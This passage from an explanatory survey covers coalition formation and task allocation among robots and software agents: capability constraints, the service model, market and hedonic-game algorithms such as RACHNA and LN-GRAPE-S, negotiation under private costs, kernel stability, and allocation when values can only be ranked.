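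Under the refined rule, a group must also decide which of its shared coalitions to abandon, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Chalkiadakis and colleagues proved that checking stability is then *coNP-complete*, even with small numbers. If someone shows how a group would gain by leaving, others can verify it quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm in every case that no such group exists.

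## What if capabilities cannot be pooled?

All the methods described so far, including those for overlapping coalitions, assume that capabilities are transferable. That assumption fits the transport firm's vehicles, but robots can seldom transfer their parts to each other.

To push a box, a robot needs a laser range finder to see where it is going and a bumper to push with. If one robot has only the laser and another has only the bumper, their capability vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1), which is exactly what the task requires. But the two robots still can't move the box, because the one with the bumper can't see where it is going.

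Robots can sometimes share capabilities over a radio link, but the helper must then meet physical constraints that keep it from going elsewhere. *Achieving Multi-Tasking Robots in Multi-Robot Tasks* (2020) gives two examples. A robot that helps another work out its position has to stay close to it, and a drone that lends its camera to a ground vehicle has to keep the camera pointed at the vehicle's target.

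### Checking where the sensors are

Vig and Adams (2006), in *Multi-robot coalition formation*, adapted Shehory and Kraus's algorithm to robots. A coalition must still have enough of everything in total, but it must also have the right things in the right places. Mouradian, Sahoo and colleagues (2017), in *A Coalition Formation Algorithm for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Large-Scale Natural Disasters*, write this second test out as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which has three parts:

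- The variables are the sensors and actuators that the task needs.
- The possible values of each variable are the robots that have that item.
- Each constraint concerns two items, and requires them to be either on the same robot or on different robots.

A coalition passes if every item can be assigned to a robot without breaking a constraint. In the box example, the laser must come from the first robot and the bumper from the second, but the constraint requires both to be on one robot, so the coalition fails. If a third robot with both parts joins, the coalition passes. A program can look for a solution by *backtracking*, which means choosing a robot for one item at a time and returning to an earlier choice whenever no robot works for the next item.

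In the 1995 valuation, this test belongs in the second step, where the agents find which open tasks a coalition can do. A coalition that fails the test gets no value for that task, and the rounds of choosing can continue as before.

The extra test takes time. If a task needs r items and the coalition has k robots, there are up to k^r ways to assign the items. Six items and three robots give up to 729, which is manageable, but no fast method is known for the general case. If every robot has every item and certain pairs of items must be on different robots, finding an assignment is the same as colouring a graph in which items are dots, robots are colours, and joined dots must have different colours. This is NP-hard with three or more colours. The method therefore relies on tasks needing few items.

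Vig's 2006 dissertation, *Multi-Robot Coalition Formation*, reports that the modified algorithm worked on a set of tasks with real robots. According to the dissertation, nobody had previously demonstrated a coalition formation algorithm on a multi-robot system. The trials are evidence that the algorithm can run on robots, which was in doubt, but not that it finds especially good allocations.

### Uneven teams

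The dissertation also introduced *coalition imbalance*, which measures how unevenly the members of a coalition contribute to its resources. A pair of robots that can carry 3 units each and a pair that can carry 5 and 1 are equal under the addition test, because both total 6. But if one robot breaks down, the even pair keeps 3 units, whereas the uneven pair may be left with 1.

Vig devised a balance coefficient to measure this, and found that balance correlated with team performance in foraging and robot soccer. Using information about balance also improved the teams. The robots in both settings do broadly similar work, and it is less obvious that balance would help a team of a crane and a truck.

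A related measure, Vig and Adams's fault tolerance coefficient, balances the benefit of spare robots against the drawback of keeping them from other tasks. Diehl and Adams (2024), in *The viability of domain constrained coalition formation for robotic collectives*, note that any version of the greedy algorithm can include it. The 1995 valuation treats spare capacity only as a loss.

### Roles instead of amounts

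The constraint test keeps the list of parts and adds rules about where they must be. The *service model* is simpler and doesn't count parts. Each robot has a list of services it can perform, such as pushing or watching, and each task needs a certain number of robots for each service. A coalition can do the task if it can fill each role with a different robot. In the older approach, the *resource model*, a coalition can do a task if its members' abilities add up to what the task needs.

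A robot with a laser but no bumper doesn't have pushing on its list of services, so the counterexample no longer applies. Diehl and Adams mention two other advantages. Robots with different hardware can offer the same service, and a user who knows little about sensors can still specify a task by asking for two pushers and a watcher.

The service model also makes it much easier to find the smallest coalition for a single task. In the resource model this is NP-hard, because any set-covering problem can be turned into it:

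1. Take any collection of sets, and create one ability for each item that they have to cover.
2. Create a task that needs one unit of every ability.
3. For each set, create a robot with one unit of each ability in that set and none of the others.

A coalition of these robots can do the task exactly when the corresponding sets cover every item. The smallest coalition is therefore the smallest cover, and a fast method for finding one would find the other. Set covering is NP-hard even if every set costs the same. (A small size limit hides the difficulty, because the agents can then try every coalition.)

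The proof depends on a robot contributing all its abilities at once. In the service model, each robot fills only one role, so a task with three roles always needs exactly three robots. It remains only to check whether the available robots can fill the roles. This is a *bipartite matching* problem, in which each member of one group pairs with at most one member of another, and fast methods for solving it have existed for decades.

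Here is a task with two pushing roles and one watching role, and three robots:

| | Can push | Can watch |
|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no |
| Z | yes | no |

If X and Y take the pushing roles first, Z has nothing to do, because it can't watch. So X switches to watching, and Z takes over X's pushing role. In larger problems the switches can form a chain, with each robot displacing another until one reaches a free role. If no chain ends in a free role, no arrangement fills more roles than the current one. Each search checks each pairing of a robot and a role at most once, so with one search per role, a hundred robots and ten roles need at most about 10,000 steps.

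Adding up services instead would give wrong answers. Two robots that can each push or watch cannot do the task above, because it has three roles and each robot can fill only one. Yet adding up their services gives two units of each, which is more than the task requires.

Matching also speeds up the rule by Service and Adams that always picks the task with the highest utility. The agents can go through the tasks once, in order of utility, and check whether the remaining robots can fill the roles. A task that fails the check can be dropped permanently, since the pool of free robots only shrinks. The guarantee of at least 1/(k + 1) of the best utility still holds, and Diehl and Adams put the running time at order n^(3/2) × m for n robots and m tasks. With 1,000 robots, n^(3/2) is about 32,000, while the corresponding term for the older method with coalitions of up to five is n^5, or 10^15.

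Choosing which tasks to do is still hard, because Service and Adams's hardness proof also covers the service model. The model also does not allow for a robot that can push and watch at the same time.

### Tasks that bid for robots

In the Contract Net, agents bid for tasks. Vig and Adams, in *Market-Based Multi-robot Coalition Formation*, reversed this in a system called RACHNA, where tasks bid for robots' services. They reasoned that bidding on a complex task requires an overview of the available robots, which a single robot lacks.

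Each task has a software agent that bids for it, and each service has an agent that represents all the robots able to provide it. A round of the auction goes like this:

1. A task agent asks the service agents for the robots it needs.
2. The service agents look for the cheapest suitable robots. The price of a robot is its current salary plus a small increase to attract it away.
3. If the total price is no more than the task's utility, the task gets the robots for the time being.

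The auction ends when a round passes in which no robot changes hands.

In one simulation, Vig and Adams used ten robots, R1 to R10, with these services:

| Robots | Services |
|---|---|
| R1, R2 | Foraging, tracking |
| R3, R4, R6, R7 | Pushing, sentry duty |
| R5, R8 | Tracking |
| R9, R10 | Sentry duty |

There were four tasks:

| Task | Roles | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 foragers, 1 sentry | 70 |
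| 2 | 2 pushers, 1 sentry | 40 |
| 3 | 1 pusher, 2 trackers | 45 |
| 4 | 2 pushers, 1 tracker | 50 |

Tasks 1, 2 and 3 arrived first and employed every robot except R7, at a minimum salary of 5. Task 4 was urgent and arrived later. It hired R7 for 5 and took R6 and R8 from task 3, raising their salaries to 10 and 20. Task 3 couldn't match the offer and had to stop. Total utility rose from 155 to 160, which is the most these robots can achieve. They can't do all four tasks because tasks 2, 3 and 4 together need five pushers and there are only four.

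Unlike the fixed prices of 1995, these salaries rise when more tasks need the same robot. In Vig and Adams's simulation with 68 robots and ten services, salaries climbed as the number of tasks rose to 100. The system also achieved higher total utility than random allocation or a greedy rule that served the best task first. But Vig and Adams acknowledge that the resulting teams depend heavily on the utilities given to the tasks.

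Diehl and Adams later found that the fixed salary increase can prevent tasks from getting big teams, because every robot hired must receive at least that increase. If the increase is 1, a task that needs 100 robots must offer at least 100 in total, so it can never get a team if its utility is 50, even when all the robots are idle. They cut the increase to 1/n, where n is the number of robots. With 1,000 robots, the same task needs to offer only 0.1, but the maximum number of bidding rounds rises from 50,000 to 50 million.

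### Robots of the same type

The ten robots in that simulation belong to only four *agent types*, which are sets of agents with identical capabilities, so it makes no difference whether R9 or R10 stands guard. Factories tend to build large fleets in batches, so a thousand robots may well belong to a handful of types.

With types, a coalition is just a list of how many agents of each type it contains. This can greatly reduce the work of finding the best allocation by dynamic programming. Let a be a list of how many agents of each type are available, and let V_i(a) be the highest total utility they can get from the first i tasks. Then

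V_i(a) = max over c ≤ a of [u_i(c) + V_{i−1}(a − c)],

where c is the list of agents sent to task i, and u_i(c) is the task's utility if those agents can do it and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with no tasks, where the value is always 0, and adds one task at a time.

In the example, the four types have 2, 4, 2 and 2 members, so there are 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 135 possible lists. For each task, the program compares at most 135 choices of c for each of 135 values of a, so four tasks take at most 72,900 comparisons. Trying every way of giving each of the ten robots one of the four tasks or none would take 5^10 checks, or almost ten million.

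With j types and n agents, there are at most about n^j lists of available agents and n^j coalitions to try for each. The running time for m tasks is therefore of order n^(2j) × m, the figure that Diehl and Adams quote from Service and Adams. It is polynomial when the number of types is fixed, but the exponent grows by two with each extra type. A hundred robots split equally between two types require at most 6.8 million comparisons per task, but a thousand split equally among four types could require more than 10^19.

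This method works without the service model, because trucks with the same capability vector are also of one type. But agents of the same type must be exactly alike. If battery charge matters to a task, two robots from the same batch may no longer count as the same type after a morning's work.

### Skill levels and alternative strategies

Types and services record what an agent can do, but not how well. Adding up skill levels doesn't solve this. If translators are graded from 1 to 5, two translators at level 3 add up to 6, which is above the top grade, yet together they may be unable to translate what a level 5 translator can.

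*Online Coalitional Skill Formation* (Cohen and Agmon, 2023) describes a coalition by the fraction of its members at each level of each skill. Each task has target fractions, and the aim is to minimize the coalition's distance from them, measured as the largest gap at any level of any skill. A coalition can therefore miss the target by being overqualified as well as underqualified.

In their setting, agents arrive one at a time, and an organiser must immediately assign each one to a task or turn it away for good. Each task has room for a fixed number of agents. For each task, the greedy rule limits the number of agents at each level to the task's target for that level, rounded up, plus an optional tolerance. The organiser accepts an agent only if doing so exceeds no limit.

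Suppose a task has ten places, and a third of its members should be at each of three levels. Rounding up gives a limit of four per level, so the team might end up with four, four and two. The third level then has 20% of the members instead of 33%, a distance of about 0.13. A shortage at one level can't be larger than the total excess at the others, and rounding adds less than one agent per level. With α levels, B places and no tolerance, the distance is therefore at most (α − 1)/B, which is 0.2 here and would be 0.02 with a hundred places.

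The guarantee applies only to the finished team, and finishing it may take a long time. If the last free place needs a rare combination of levels, the organiser has to turn away every agent without it. Cohen and Agmon give an example in which at least 1,000 agents must arrive on average before the greedy rule completes the team.

If the organiser knows how common each kind of agent is, it can fix in advance how often to accept each kind. Suppose half the arrivals are at level 1 and half at level 2, and a quarter of a task's team should be at level 1. The organiser accepts everyone at level 2 and a third of those at level 1. Two thirds of all arrivals get a place, and the team approaches the desired mix as it grows. Cohen and Agmon find the acceptance rates that fill the teams fastest, and give two algorithms that learn the distribution when the organiser doesn't know it. In their experiments,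 more varied skills often led to worse assignments.

Fractions describe the make-up of a team but not its strength. A team of five and a team of fifty can have the same fractions, so the organiser must already know how many agents the task needs. The model seems better suited to panels and crowdsourced work than to lifting a generator.

Sometimes a team that lacks the required abilities can do the job in another way. *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation* (2021) gives each task several strategies with different requirements. For example, one search strategy suits slow robots with a large sensing radius, while fast robots with short-range sensors would need another. When a new team arrives, the program assigns its robots to tasks and picks a strategy for each task, minimizing the mismatch between the robots' traits and the strategies' requirements.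 If it can't meet the requirements in full, it accepts the closest fit. The model still adds up the robots' traits within a team, but a task's requirements depend on the strategy chosen.

### Ten thousand robots

Matching and dynamic programming usually run on one computer that has information about every robot. Diehl and Adams consider disasters in which that is impractical. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, for example, mobile phone service was down for several days, and responders had only small temporary networks. In such conditions, a large group of robots has to divide up the work itself without sending much data.

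One family of methods for this started with GRAPE, published by Jang, Shin and Tsourdos in 2018. It treats allocation as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could join. The robots have a common owner, so their preferences come from a formula. In the version that Diehl and Adams tested, a robot's reward for joining a task is

(u/d) × e^(1 − |C|/d),

where u is the task's utility, d is the number of robots it needs, and |C| is the number it would have. For a task with a utility of 12 that needs three robots, one robot alone would get 7.8, two would get 5.6 each, three would get 4 and four would get 2.9. The reward falls as the coalition grows, which spreads the robots out, but the total is highest at exactly three robots, where it equals 12.

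Each robot picks the task with the highest reward and broadcasts its record of which robot is doing which task. If two records differ, the robots keep the one with more updates and use a time stamp to break ties, so only one robot's change is kept each round. The process stops at a *Nash stable* allocation, where no robot can get a higher reward by switching tasks on its own. This version works only if all the robots are alike. GRAPE-S added services, but every robot still had to keep track of every other robot and send them all long messages.

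*Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) combines the game with agent types in an algorithm called LN-GRAPE-S. Robots with the same set of capabilities choose a leader at random, and only the leaders play. If there are ten capabilities and each robot has one, ten leaders negotiate for up to 10,000 robots.

A leader looks at each task that could use its followers and works out how many to send: the largest shortage that they could fill, or all the free followers if there are too few. It chooses the task where this adds the most utility. For each capability, the utility is

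c × e^(1 − c/s),

where s is the number of units the task needs and c is the number it has. For s = 4, the values are:

| Units assigned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2.12 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.89 |

The process can't go on forever. Let the potential be the sum of these utilities over all tasks and capabilities. When a leader changes its allocation, the potential changes by exactly that leader's gain, because nothing else in the sum is affected. Leaders move only if they gain, so the potential rises with every move and no allocation can recur. Since there are finitely many allocations, the leaders must eventually reach one where no leader gains by moving alone.

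That allocation may not be the best. Suppose one robot can push, another can push and track, and they belong to different leaders. Task A needs a pusher, and task B needs pushing and tracking. If the first robot is on B and the second is on A, only A gets done. Moving either robot alone adds nothing, but swapping them would complete both tasks.

The potential also differs from the value of the finished work. If four robots go to four separate tasks that each need four robots, the potential is 8.5 and no task gets done. If they all go to one of those tasks, they finish it, but the potential is only 4. The rule that leaders send as many followers as a task can use helps avoid the first outcome, though the convergence proof doesn't depend on that rule.

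A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the importance of the task. It is GRAPE's total reward with the utility u replaced by the number of units needed. A leader with too few followers would therefore start with the task that needs the most followers, and an injured person who needs one robot would come last. Pusalkar and Adams gave their test tasks utilities between 1 and 50, but the robots in every test could do all the tasks at once, so the leaders never had to skip an important one.

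They compared LN-GRAPE-S with GRAPE-S and with LeaderGRAPE-S, an earlier version in which each leader runs a separate game among its own followers. The results for 10,000 robots with two capabilities each were:

| Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 h 2 min, 3,341 MB | 57 min, 960 MB | 49 s, 0.6 MB |
| 1,000 | 43 h, 4,888 MB | 5 h 53 min, 960 MB | 1 h 54 min, 3.7 MB |
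| 5,000 | 107 h 13 min, 5,706 MB | 8 h 44 min, 960 MB | 24 h 30 min, 6.5 MB |

Across all tests, LN-GRAPE-S was on average 29 times faster than GRAPE-S and sent 825 times less data. The saving in data is the more convincing result, since it follows from having so few players. The times come from different computers, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

LN-GRAPE-S was slower than LeaderGRAPE-S whenever there were half as many tasks as robots. It gains speed by sending followers in batches, but with 5,000 tasks for 10,000 robots, the average coalition has only two members. A full day is also too long for disaster response, where Diehl and Adams aim for less than five minutes.

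The new algorithm reached 100% of the possible utility in every setting but one. In the exception, with 1,000 robots, ten tasks and two capabilities per robot, it averaged 89.5%, and its worst result was 63%. Pusalkar and Adams attribute the shortfall to robots that took both their capabilities to a task that needed only one.

GRAPE-S and LeaderGRAPE-S follow the service model, but LN-GRAPE-S allows a robot to supply both its capabilities to the same task. A robot that can push and watch may therefore fill both roles, even if the watcher has to stand on the far side of the box. For robots with two capabilities, the algorithms were solving slightly different problems, and some coalitions that LN-GRAPE-S accepts would fail under the stricter service model.

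All the tests simulated the robots on a single computer, with instant messages and a direct link between every pair, conditions that a damaged network wouldn't provide. Pusalkar and Adams still have to test the algorithm on separate machines and find a way to cope when a leader breaks down. They also gave each robot at most two of the ten capabilities, which allows at most 55 sets of capabilities and so at most 55 leaders. If robots could have up to four, there could be 385 leaders.

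## What if agents disagree about what a task is worth?

In the methods described so far, every agent calculates the same value for a given coalition. The transport firm's agents can do this because they use one price list, but independent companies have no such list. Suppose a customer offers 135 for the delivery of a generator, which requires driving, lifting and a road escort. Three companies could do the job together. Each knows its own costs exactly but can only guess the others' from what such work usually costs, say 40 for the driving, 30 for the lifting and 20 for the escort.

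At these costs, the job makes a profit of 45. If the escort will really cost 22, the escort company knows the profit is only 43, but the other two can't work this out. The agents therefore can't divide up the work of valuing coalitions as before, because whoever values a coalition lacks some of the figures. The greedy rounds fail too, because agents with different estimates may disagree about which coalition has the lowest weight.

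The companies could announce their costs and go back to a shared calculation, but each would have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they cover everyone's reported costs from the payment and split the rest equally. If the escort company honestly reports its cost of 20, it receives 20 + 15 = 35. If it claims 26, the apparent profit falls from 45 to 39, and it receives 26 + 13 = 39. It gains 4, two thirds of the exaggeration, at its partners' expense. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013) cites a 2004 study by Belmonte and colleagues in which some agents gained by misreporting their costs.

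### Letting the optimist take the risk

If two agents expect different returns from the same job, someone has to bear the loss when the higher estimate is wrong. In 1994, Ketchpel proposed settling this with an auction between the two. The winner manages the job, guaranteeing the other agent a fixed payment and keeping whatever else the work brings in.

In his example, agent A expects the job to bring in 100 and agent B expects 80. A first offers B 60, and B offers A 15. Both would rather manage, because A expects to keep 40 that way and B expects to keep 65. Each raises its offer by 1 per round until one prefers to be paid. After three rounds, A is offering 63, while B would expect only 80 − 18 = 62 from managing, so B accepts.

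Ketchpel proved that the agent with the higher estimate always becomes the manager. If A is the manager and the job brings in only 70, B still gets its 63 and A is left with 7. The rule is fair in that A pays for its own mistake, but it tends to put the most over-optimistic agent in charge.

The auction doesn't reward honesty either. If B bids as though it expected 90, it holds out for five more rounds and A pays 68. B only has to avoid going past A's estimate of 100, because it would then become the manager of a job it considers overpriced.

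### A request for proposals

In 2003, Kraus, Shehory and Gilad Taase studied jobs like the generator delivery, where a business publishes a request for proposals and several companies must work together to answer it. Their 2004 paper, *The Advantages of Compromising in Coalition Formation with Incomplete Information*, restated the method and its main results and added new ways of dividing the payment.

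Each task consists of subtasks. All the agents know the price of each task and who can do which subtask, but an agent's costs are private. An agent can join one coalition at a time and do one subtask in it, and the customer pays nothing for an unfinished task. A neutral manager runs the negotiation in rounds:

1. The manager announces the price of each open task and puts the agents in random order.
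2. Each agent in turn either proposes a coalition or accepts a proposal that it has received. A proposal names the members, says who will do which subtask, and divides the price among them.
3. An agent that has made a proposal must wait for the replies, so it can't accept anyone else's in that round.
4. If all the members accept, the coalition claims the task. The first capable coalition to claim a task gets it, and its members leave the negotiation.
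5. The manager lowers the price of the remaining tasks and starts the next round.

Proposals to the manager are binding. The agents also send each other offers through the manager, who can detect and penalise private deals.

An agent that turns down a reasonable offer will therefore face a lower price in the next round, and its partners may have left by then. This protocol also avoids the problem of exaggerated costs, because agents never report their costs, though they can still hold out for more money. Airiau notes that agents could also gain in some settings by hiding a skill, but here everyone's skills are public.

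### Choosing partners

Finding the best possible strategy would take too long, so the agents use simple rules to rank the coalitions they could join. Kraus and colleagues compared two:

- The *marginal* rule ranks coalitions by estimated profit, which is the price of the task minus the members' estimated costs.
- The *expert* rule favours coalitions in which the agent can do subtasks that few or none of the other members can do.

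A crane company using the marginal rule looks for a well-paid job and cheap partners, while one using the expert rule prefers a group with no other crane. Either way, it proposes the coalition at the top of its list unless someone has already offered it at least as much as it expects to earn there.

Kraus and colleagues tested the rules in six settings:

| Agents | Tasks | Subtasks per task | Most tasks the agents could complete |
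|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

For each setting, they generated up to 1,500 random cases. Half the subtasks were specialised. Each agent had a 40% chance of being able to do a given ordinary subtask and a 15% chance of being able to do a given specialised one. With six agents, there was a 38% chance that nobody could do a given specialised subtask, so the agents often could not complete every task.

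For this reason, Kraus and colleagues measured profits against the total profit that a central program could find for the same case by *hill climbing*, rather than against the total price of the tasks. Hill climbing improves an allocation step by step until no small change helps. It can stop short of the optimum, so the comparison may make the rules look somewhat better than they are.

The expected cost of a subtask was between 1 and 99, and the price of a task was 1.5 times the sum of the expected costs of its subtasks. Actual costs varied around the expected ones with a standard deviation of 2. The agents knew everyone's actual costs in one version of the experiment and only the expected costs in the other.

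Kraus and colleagues describe both rules as doing well against the benchmark. The marginal rule did better than the expert rule when the agents knew one another's costs, and worse when they didn't. Agents earned more with full information under both rules, but the gain was far larger under the marginal rule. This is plausible because the expert rule relies on skills, which are public in both versions, while the marginal rule relies on costs. Agents with different cost estimates may rank different coalitions first and reject one another's proposals.

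### Settling for less than an equal share

In the 2003 experiments, a trusted manager divided each coalition's profit equally. Kraus and colleagues later called this too naive for self-interested agents, and let the agent that proposes a coalition also propose the division. It has to use estimated costs. For the generator delivery, two simple divisions are:

| | Usual cost | Payment with equal profits | Payment with profits in proportion to cost |
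|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Lifting | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Escort | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Equal division often fails by a small margin. Suppose the driving company proposes it, and the escort company's real cost is 22. The escort company would make 35 − 22 = 13, but it calculates the total profit as 43 and an equal share as 14.33, so it refuses. If this coalition was its first choice, it would refuse whenever its cost was even slightly above the usual figure. If each partner refuses half the time, both partners accept only one proposal in four. In a coalition of five, all four partners would accept only one in sixteen.

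Kraus and colleagues therefore let agents compromise. An agent keeps only a fraction α of its equal share and offers the rest to its partners. With α = 0.8, the driving company takes a profit of 12 instead of 15 and offers the others 16.5 each. The escort company now makes 14.5, so it accepts even if it insists on its full share. If it also settles for 80% of its share, it accepts unless its cost is more than about 6 above the usual figure. In the experiments, 6 is three standard deviations, so the company would almost never refuse.

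In the first test of this idea, all the agents but one insisted on their full share. The remaining agent earned the most relative to the others at α = 0.8 when costs were private and at α = 0.9 when they were known, though in the second case 0.9 was not significantly better than 0.8. An agent's profit fell sharply when it demanded 2% more than its equal share.

When all the agents used α = 0.8 and costs were private, total profit rose significantly, and the expert rule lost its advantage over the marginal rule. When costs were known, compromise helped the expert rule but not the marginal rule, though the expert rule still earned less than the marginal rule.

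If all the agents set α to 0, they would sign every contract at once, but a single agent could then profit by demanding more. Kraus and colleagues found that when all the agents used 0.8, none did better by switching alone to any of several other values. They call 0.8 a dominant strategy, which normally means a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Their tests support only the weaker claim that no other tested value is better for an agent when all the others use 0.8.

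The result probably also depends on the disagreements being small. An agent's real cost was usually within 4 of its expected cost, and expected costs averaged about 50. A 20% concession easily covers a gap of that size, but companies that know much less about one another might have to give up more than the deal is worth.

Time pressure also matters, but the published discount factor of 0.01 is hard to interpret. It presumably means that prices fall by 1% per round, yet using it in the published formula for a coalition's profit would cut prices by 99%.

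### What the kernel balances

Equal division doesn't account for members that could do better elsewhere. A company with other offers can reasonably ask for more, and Shehory and Kraus (1999) based their method for self-interested agents on this idea in *Feasible Formation of Coalitions Among Autonomous Agents in Nonsuperadditive Environments*. The method uses the *kernel*, a concept from game theory that compares how much each member of a pair could gain, or how little it would lose, by leaving the other.

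Suppose a truck company can earn 2 alone, a crane company can earn 4 alone, and together they can earn 10. If they take 5 each, the truck company would lose 3 by leaving and the crane company only 1. The crane company has the stronger position, so the truck company pays it half the difference between those losses, which is 1. The truck company now receives 4 and the crane company 6, and each would lose 2 by leaving. Each company gets what it could earn alone plus half of the 4 they gain by cooperating.

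With more agents, the alternatives include other coalitions. The *excess* of a coalition is its value minus the total its members receive now. An agent's *surplus* over a partner is the highest excess of any coalition that includes the agent and excludes that partner. A division is in the kernel if, for every two members of the same coalition, either their surpluses over each other are equal or the one with the smaller surplus receives no more than it could earn alone.

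Say an escort company joins the market. It earns 1 alone, could earn 7 together with the crane company, and has no use for the truck. The excess of the crane and escort pair is 7 − 6 − 1 = 0, so the crane company would no longer lose anything by leaving the truck company. The truck company's surplus is still −2, so it pays the crane company another 1, which leaves the truck company with 3 and the crane company with 7. The truck company earns less even though its own abilities and the value of its coalition haven't changed.

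A kernel division exists whenever the members can all receive at least what they would earn alone. In the earlier example of the three letter carriers, equal shares are in the kernel because all three have equally good alternatives. Any two could still do better by leaving the third, so although a kernel division balances the members' claims against one another, it does not guarantee that they will stay.

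*Kernel Stable Coalition Formation*, a student presentation by Khalesi and Nord (2010), describes two versions of the 1999 method. In the exhaustive version, the agents calculate all the coalition values and send them to one another. They then divide the possible coalition structures among themselves, find a kernel division for each, and discard any result that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This is practical only for small groups. The other version needs less computation and considers only coalitions within a range of sizes. Coalitions propose mergers to one another until no beneficial proposals remain or time runs out. An optional second stage also allows proposals that break up existing coalitions.

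To find the division, the agents start from any split of the money and repeat three steps:

1. They calculate every member's surplus over each of its partners.
2. They find the pair with the largest difference.
3. The weaker agent pays the stronger one half the difference, or less if it would otherwise fall below what it could earn alone.

Reaching the exact kernel may take infinitely many payments, so the agents stop when the largest difference between their surpluses is a small enough fraction of the total value. *The Kernel*, a set of lecture notes, gives an upper bound on the number of payments, which is about 66 for ten agents if the starting difference equals the total value and the tolerance is 1%. But the surpluses change after every payment, and recalculating them requires searching the permitted coalitions again. In Shehory and Kraus's simulations, the method increased the agents'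 benefits within a reasonable time.

According to Khalesi and Nord, the agents in the exhaustive version exchange the details of their calculations so others can detect and cancel a dishonest division. This check can catch false arithmetic, but not a false cost if only one agent knows the true one. Kraus and colleagues note that the 1999 method assumes known coalition values.

### Two kinds of stability

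Kraus and colleagues adapted the kernel to private costs by having the proposer estimate everybody's profits, including those of agents outside its coalition. They then compared it with the simpler divisions. One measure was the average *demand*, the size of the payments that stronger members could still claim from weaker ones. A lower figure means less reason to break up a coalition after it has formed:

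| Division | Costs private | Costs known |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Kernel, α = 0.8 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Equal | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| Equal, α = 0.8 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Proportional | 5.33 | 5.47 |

The kernel did best on this measure, as expected, but in most cases the agents earned substantially less with it than with equal division. Agents using the kernel often offered a weak agent no profit, and an agent that expected an equal share would refuse. Even when all the others used the kernel, a single agent gained by switching to equal division. Agents also gained by switching from proportional to equal division and lost by switching the other way.

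The kernel is meant to keep existing coalitions together, but this protocol already does that by making contracts binding. The agents' main difficulty was signing a contract before the price fell or their partners left, and equal division with a compromise worked best for that. If companies could break their contracts, the kernel might be the better choice, especially since compromise raised the average demand in every comparison in the table.

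In *Fuzzy Kernel-Stable Coalitions Between Rational Agents* (2003), Blankenburg, Klusch and Shehory extended the kernel to coalitions whose values are uncertain. Airiau explains that a division is then stable with some degree of certainty. This version still needs numerical values, as do the auction and the request for proposals. The escort company may be wrong about its partners' costs, but it can subtract its own costs from each payment and compare the results. If it knew only that it preferred one job to another, it could not calculate an equal share, or 80% of one.

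## Can tasks be allocated when their values can only be ranked?

A dispatcher may be sure that a generator matters more than a crate without being able to say how much more. One can test whether a method would still work for this dispatcher by changing the values in an example while keeping their order. A method that uses only the order will make the same choices.

### The same order with different numbers

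In the four-vehicle example, two coalition structures both have a total value of 9. Squaring the values or taking their square roots keeps the coalitions in the same order, because all the values involved are positive. But each change breaks the tie between the structures, and in opposite directions:

| | A1 + A4 on t1, A2 + A3 on t2 | A1 + A2 + A3 on t1, A4 on t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 8 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
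| Squares | 64 + 1 = 65 | 25 + 16 = 41 |
| Square roots | 2.83 + 1 = 3.83 | 2.24 + 2 = 4.24 |

All three rows fit the same ranking, so a dispatcher who has only the ranking can't tell which structure has the higher total.

The lowest-weight rule of 1995, which favours the highest product of value and number of members, fails the test too. A1 + A4 wins by 16 to 15 with the original values, and by a wider margin with their squares. With square roots, its product is 5.66, while A1 + A2 + A3 and A1 + A2 + A4 both have 6.71, so a coalition of three forms first. If the tie-break favours A1 + A2 + A4, only the crane remains, and it can't do t2 alone, so the firm loses a delivery because of the change of scale.

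*Using the Sugeno Integral in Optimal Assignment Problems with Qualitative Utilities* (Drissi Oudghiri, Perny and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example with four agents and four tasks, one for each agent. The agents grade each task ++, +, 0, − or −−. If these grades count as 3, 2, 1, −2 and −3, the best assignment has the grades 0, +, 0 and +, which total 6. Another assignment, with the grades ++, +, + and −, totals 5. If the grades count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 instead, the second assignment is the best, with 3 against 2 for the first. Both scales look reasonable, and the agents' grades give no reason to prefer either.

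### Rules that use only the order

The utility rule of Service and Adams can allocate tasks whose values can only be ranked, because it always picks the highest-ranked task that some coalition can do. It still needs capability vectors, but a firm can measure volume and lifting capacity even if it can't put a number on a task's importance.

The rule still guarantees at least 1/(k + 1) of the best total utility when values can only be ranked, because it can make the same choices for any non-negative utilities that fit the ranking. With k = 3, the dispatcher is sure of at least a quarter of the best total. But the guarantee is less informative, because the dispatcher can't calculate the total achieved or the best total. The dispatcher therefore can't tell whether the firm is losing three quarters of the best total or nothing.

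If the firm has a strict ranking of every possible coalition with its task, it can get the highest possible total value by always forming the highest-ranked coalition still available, provided each coalition is worth at least k + 1 times the next in the ranking. By the counting argument behind the guarantee, each choice rules out at most k + 1 coalitions from any other structure, all of them lower in the ranking. With values spaced this way, those coalitions together can't be worth more than the one the firm chose. With k = 3, values of 64, 16, 4 and 1 are far enough apart, but 8, 5, 4 and 1 are not.

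Other rules also need only the order, and they don't all agree. Drissi Oudghiri and colleagues list several, including these two:

- *Max-min* judges an allocation by its worst result. In the example, it favours A1 + A2 + A3 with A4, because 4 ranks above 1. (An undone task has to count as the worst result of all, or the firm could improve its score by dropping t2.)
- *Leximax* compares the best results first and moves down the list only to break ties. It favours A1 + A4 with A2 + A3, because 8 ranks above 5.

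Rescaling doesn't affect either rule's choice, but the firm must first decide whether it cares more about its best job or its worst, and it can't determine that from a ranking of coalitions.

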